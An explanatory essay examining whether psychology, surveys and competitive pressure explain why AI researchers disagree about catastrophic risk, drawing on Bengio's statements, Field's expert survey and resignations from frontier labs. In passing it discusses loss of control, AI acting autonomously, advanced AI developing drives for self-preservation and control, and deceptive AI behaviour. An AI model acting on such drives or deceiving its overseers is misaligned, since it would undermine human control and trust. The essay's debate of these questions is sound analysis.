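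Even if every company adopted the method, people could still use AI to seize power. Bengio told Wiblin in April that a worldwide dictatorship built on AI was probably even more likely than loss of control, because he could now see a way to keep control. That ranking seems premature, since it relies on a safeguard that nobody has built at full scale, and by September he was again warning about agents acting on their own.

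He also told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was too much for him. He no longer gives a probability of catastrophe, so the size of his "big margin" is unknown, but Wiblin recalled that he had put the probability at 20% in 2023. If his estimate had since fallen to 2%, he would have good reason to feel more hopeful, but the risk would still be twice the 1% he calls unacceptable.

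## Does psychology explain why AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk?

In part of his August 2023 essay, Bengio asked why rational colleagues who shared humanist values disagreed so strongly about AI. He observed that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and that this gives them the energy to carry on. Researchers who accept that AI might cause a catastrophe have to question their own role and the value of their work. This is painful, he argued, so human nature pushes them towards "brushing aside these thoughts or finding comfort in reassuring arguments".

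In psychology, cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions, such as "I do good" and "my work may end in disaster". Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence unevenly, usually without noticing, to reach the conclusion one wants to be true. It can relieve the discomfort, but a researcher can also change jobs, or keep both beliefs and avoid thinking about them. Dissonance theory therefore predicts pressure on researchers, but not how any one of them will respond.

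In 2023 Bengio wrote more loosely of "confirmation or self-serving biases", without using either term, and said that such biases most likely still affected his own thinking. He asked people on both sides, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty. He objected both to colleagues who were sure of doom and to those who ridiculed other people's views as science fiction, as he had done himself in 2018.

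### Same data, different forecasts

Bengio also compared overconfident researchers to machine-learning models that fit the same data equally well but disagree strongly where there is none. Suppose the data are the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The formula *y* = *x* fits them perfectly, and so does *y* = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3). At *x* = 10, the first formula gives 10 and the second gives 514. Nobody has data on machines more intelligent than people, so forecasts about them can also differ widely.

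His remedy was to keep every view consistent with facts and logic and combine them, as Bayesian statisticians do. If someone gives 90% weight to the view that AI poses no catastrophic risk and 10% to a colleague's view that the risk is 20%, the combined risk is 2%.

The comparison makes psychology less necessary as an explanation for the disagreement. Researchers with no self-image to protect could still disagree widely about AI in 2040 because they extrapolate differently from the same evidence. Bias better explains why so many researchers are sure of their views than why those views differ.

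Bengio did not think that action had to wait until researchers agreed. He drew on a point from Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, that being cautious means something different in science than in decision-making. In 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, as a scientist might to avoid claiming too much. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions, as a decision-maker might to avoid being unprepared.

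Szilard was right about the physics, and Fermi himself ran the first chain reaction in 1942. But the example supports Bengio's point less neatly than he suggests. Szilard urged colleagues to keep their results secret, but he also helped draft Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt as a precaution against a German bomb, and that letter set the United States on the way to building its own. AI companies make much the same argument when they say they must build powerful systems before someone worse does.

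### Precaution without a probability

Talking to Wiblin in May 2026, Bengio appealed to the precautionary principle, the rule that a possible catastrophe justifies protective action even when its probability is unknown. He said that nobody knows whether the probability for AI is 0.1%, 1% or 90%, and that respected people disagree. He concluded that society should invest much more in safety research and give companies stronger incentives to behave well. Bengio can make this argument without knowing which side is biased, because the disagreement is itself evidence of uncertainty.

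For the same reason, he declined to give a "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Giving a number would commit him to a claim about the future that no scientific data can support. He added that he would be happy only with a probability of something like 10⁻²⁰.

That last remark can't work as a rule for making decisions. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, which would justify a very expensive precaution, while a one-in-a-trillion chance means less than a hundredth of a death. Precautions also have drawbacks, and Wiblin said he would accept a little more risk than Bengio because AI could reduce other dangers. Bengio replied that his demand for 99.999% safety applied only to deceptive behaviour by AI. The principle is a good reason not to wait for a precise estimate, but anyone deciding how much to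 slow down still needs a rough one.

### From human nature to "motivated reasoning"

Bengio gave a firmer diagnosis in January 2026, when he told Goldman that competition pushes AI companies to see their work as inherently beneficial. He called this motivated cognition: "We don't even allow certain thoughts to arise" when they would damage our picture of ourselves. He said he had seen his own research the same way.

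In May he was more specific about the motive, saying he had paid little attention to loss of control because he was working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about that work. "It's not money," he told Wiblin. He said he had been drawn unconsciously towards pleasant thoughts, and that the same happens to people in companies who are not choosing to deceive themselves. He added that people who have publicly said that all will be well find it hard to back down.

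On 8 October 2026, Transformer published Bengio's open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning, believing what I needed to believe". He used to tell himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. When ChatGPT came out, "the cognitive dissonance became too much".

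Bengio's record fits some parts of this explanation better than others. He did allow the threatening thoughts to arise. He signed principles on AI safety in 2017, doubted that anyone could assure alignment, and took Russell's argument seriously in the 2019 debate. "Minimized", his word in the letter, is more accurate. His timeline is the most likely example of motivated reasoning. He admitted in 2017 that human-level AI might be ten years off, but he kept working as though it were remote, which made his other beliefs comfortable. But the systems of 2019 were weak, and many people with no career to protect also thought the danger was distant. His wish to feel good about his work was presumably as strong in 2022 as before, so it cannot explain why he changed his mind that winter.

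### The same charge in reverse

A researcher may want AI to be safe and also be right that it is, so a motive for a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. To find out whether AI is safe, someone has to examine the AI itself.

Wiblin objected that sceptics make the same kind of charge against people who warn about AI, saying that they have read too much science fiction or want to believe that their safety work matters. He finds this frustrating and unpersuasive when people say it about him, so he doubted that Bengio's version would persuade anyone else. The charge is at least as plausible against Bengio now as it was in 2019. His new identity, non-profit and public reputation all depend on the danger being real, and his October letter invited its readers to leave their employers for organisations like his own.

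Bengio agreed with the objection. He said that people who want precaution have to answer the arguments against it one by one, though this is a lot of work and "not very effective". He also said that he and Wiblin might be wrong. Psychology may help researchers notice their own bias, but it can't settle a dispute such as the one with LeCun over whether engineers can build in reliable guardrails.

### What surveys show

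Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for five of them:

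| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

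Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some see AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off, and others see it as a future agent that will develop its own drives. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought such risks were overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements, so many respondents neither dismissed the risks nor were alarmed by them.

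The groups are very small, probably seven safety researchers and fourteen industry researchers, since their averages are all whole numbers of sevenths and fourteenths respectively. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. With so few people, the differences between academics and industry researchers are too small to mean much, but they don't suggest that working for a company makes researchers generally more dismissive. That supports Bengio's remark about money but doesn't test his point about self-image, since academics also want to feel good about their work.

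Field attributes the disagreement to unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the subject of the 2019 debate. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Bengio similarly complained to Wiblin that many machine-learning researchers have not taken the time to read the safety papers.

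Unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts probably explains part of the disagreement, but less than Field suggests. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation may exist because people who are already worried read more about safety. And 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so a good number had the idea without knowing the term.

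Field also gave respondents one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Field suggested that people may be defensive about their beliefs, as Bengio's theory would predict. But the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past it, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. An expert might also reasonably keep a considered view after reading one excerpt. Bengio told Wiblin that he changes minds when he can talk to somebody for hours.

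Technical forecasts look like a better explanation. Safety researchers were much more likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI, and much less likely to think it too far away to worry about. Bengio's case fits this explanation, since he changed his mind when his timeline shortened. But timing doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because LeCun now has a short timeline too and still expects people to stay in control.

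A single survey can't show whether a researcher's forecast is honest or just comfortable to believe. Someone would have to follow the same researchers as they moved into or out of work on more capable AI, and see whether their risk estimates changed as well.

### People who accept the risk and keep building

Denial does not explain why some researchers believe the danger is real and keep working on AI anyway. Jacob Coxon trained AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026. He told Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he had discussed his decision with many colleagues. Most broadly agreed that the industry's direction carried significant risks, according to the interview in The Bhutanese. They stayed because of an atmosphere of "almost resignation". They had accepted that the race was happening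 and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

Two people still at Anthropic publicly backed him, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If a threatened self-image produced denial, senior staff should deny the risk most, because they have the most invested. Anthropic attracts people who were already worried, so this is imperfect evidence against the simple version of Bengio's theory.

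These are not just a few unusual people. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing development, because each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and in September he wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model, according to Nolan.

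Competition can produce this without any denial. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it races against a careless rival, 12% if it stops and the rival continues, and 1% if both stop. It would prefer that both stop, but racing looks safer as long as the rival continues. Benton (2026) argued in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

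Career incentives also affect what people do more than what they believe. Bengio told Wiblin that many of his students seem to agree that AI is dangerous but then think of their careers, their families and a good salary. He put this down to status, since they don't need millions of dollars a year. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. Fear can have the same effect. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that former colleagues had become afraid to speak after OpenAI dismissed the three of them. An outsider could easily mistake that silence for a lack of concern. They also wrote that the company's mission had been central to their lives, but this attachment had not stopped them from working on its risks.

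In his October letter, Bengio quoted Coxon's remark about resignation and granted that there are "real reasons to continue" at a frontier company, above all access to information and resources. He still asked safety-minded staff to leave, because he thought their efforts were not slowing the race enough. A month earlier, Hubinger and Marks had publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed in their jobs. The usual case for staying is that one resignation hardly slows a company but leaves it with fewer people who worry about the risks. The strength of that case depends on whether managers listen to them. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, summarised New York magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They had known about the risks before they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they lost trust in the companies' leaders.

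A looser version of Bengio's theory can also explain the people who stay. Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that it takes him time to absorb the danger emotionally. Bengio said much the same about reading Russell. Fatalism can also be comforting, because if nobody can stop the race, nobody is to blame for it. But the theory then explains denial, acceptance and resignation equally well, so it can't explain why someone responds in one of these ways rather than another.

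Psychology better explains what companies believe about themselves. In the example above, the company races only because it thinks a rival would be more dangerous, and Bengio wrote in the letter that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally. At most one of them can be right, so the others are overrating themselves, and the wish to feel good about one's work is a likely cause.
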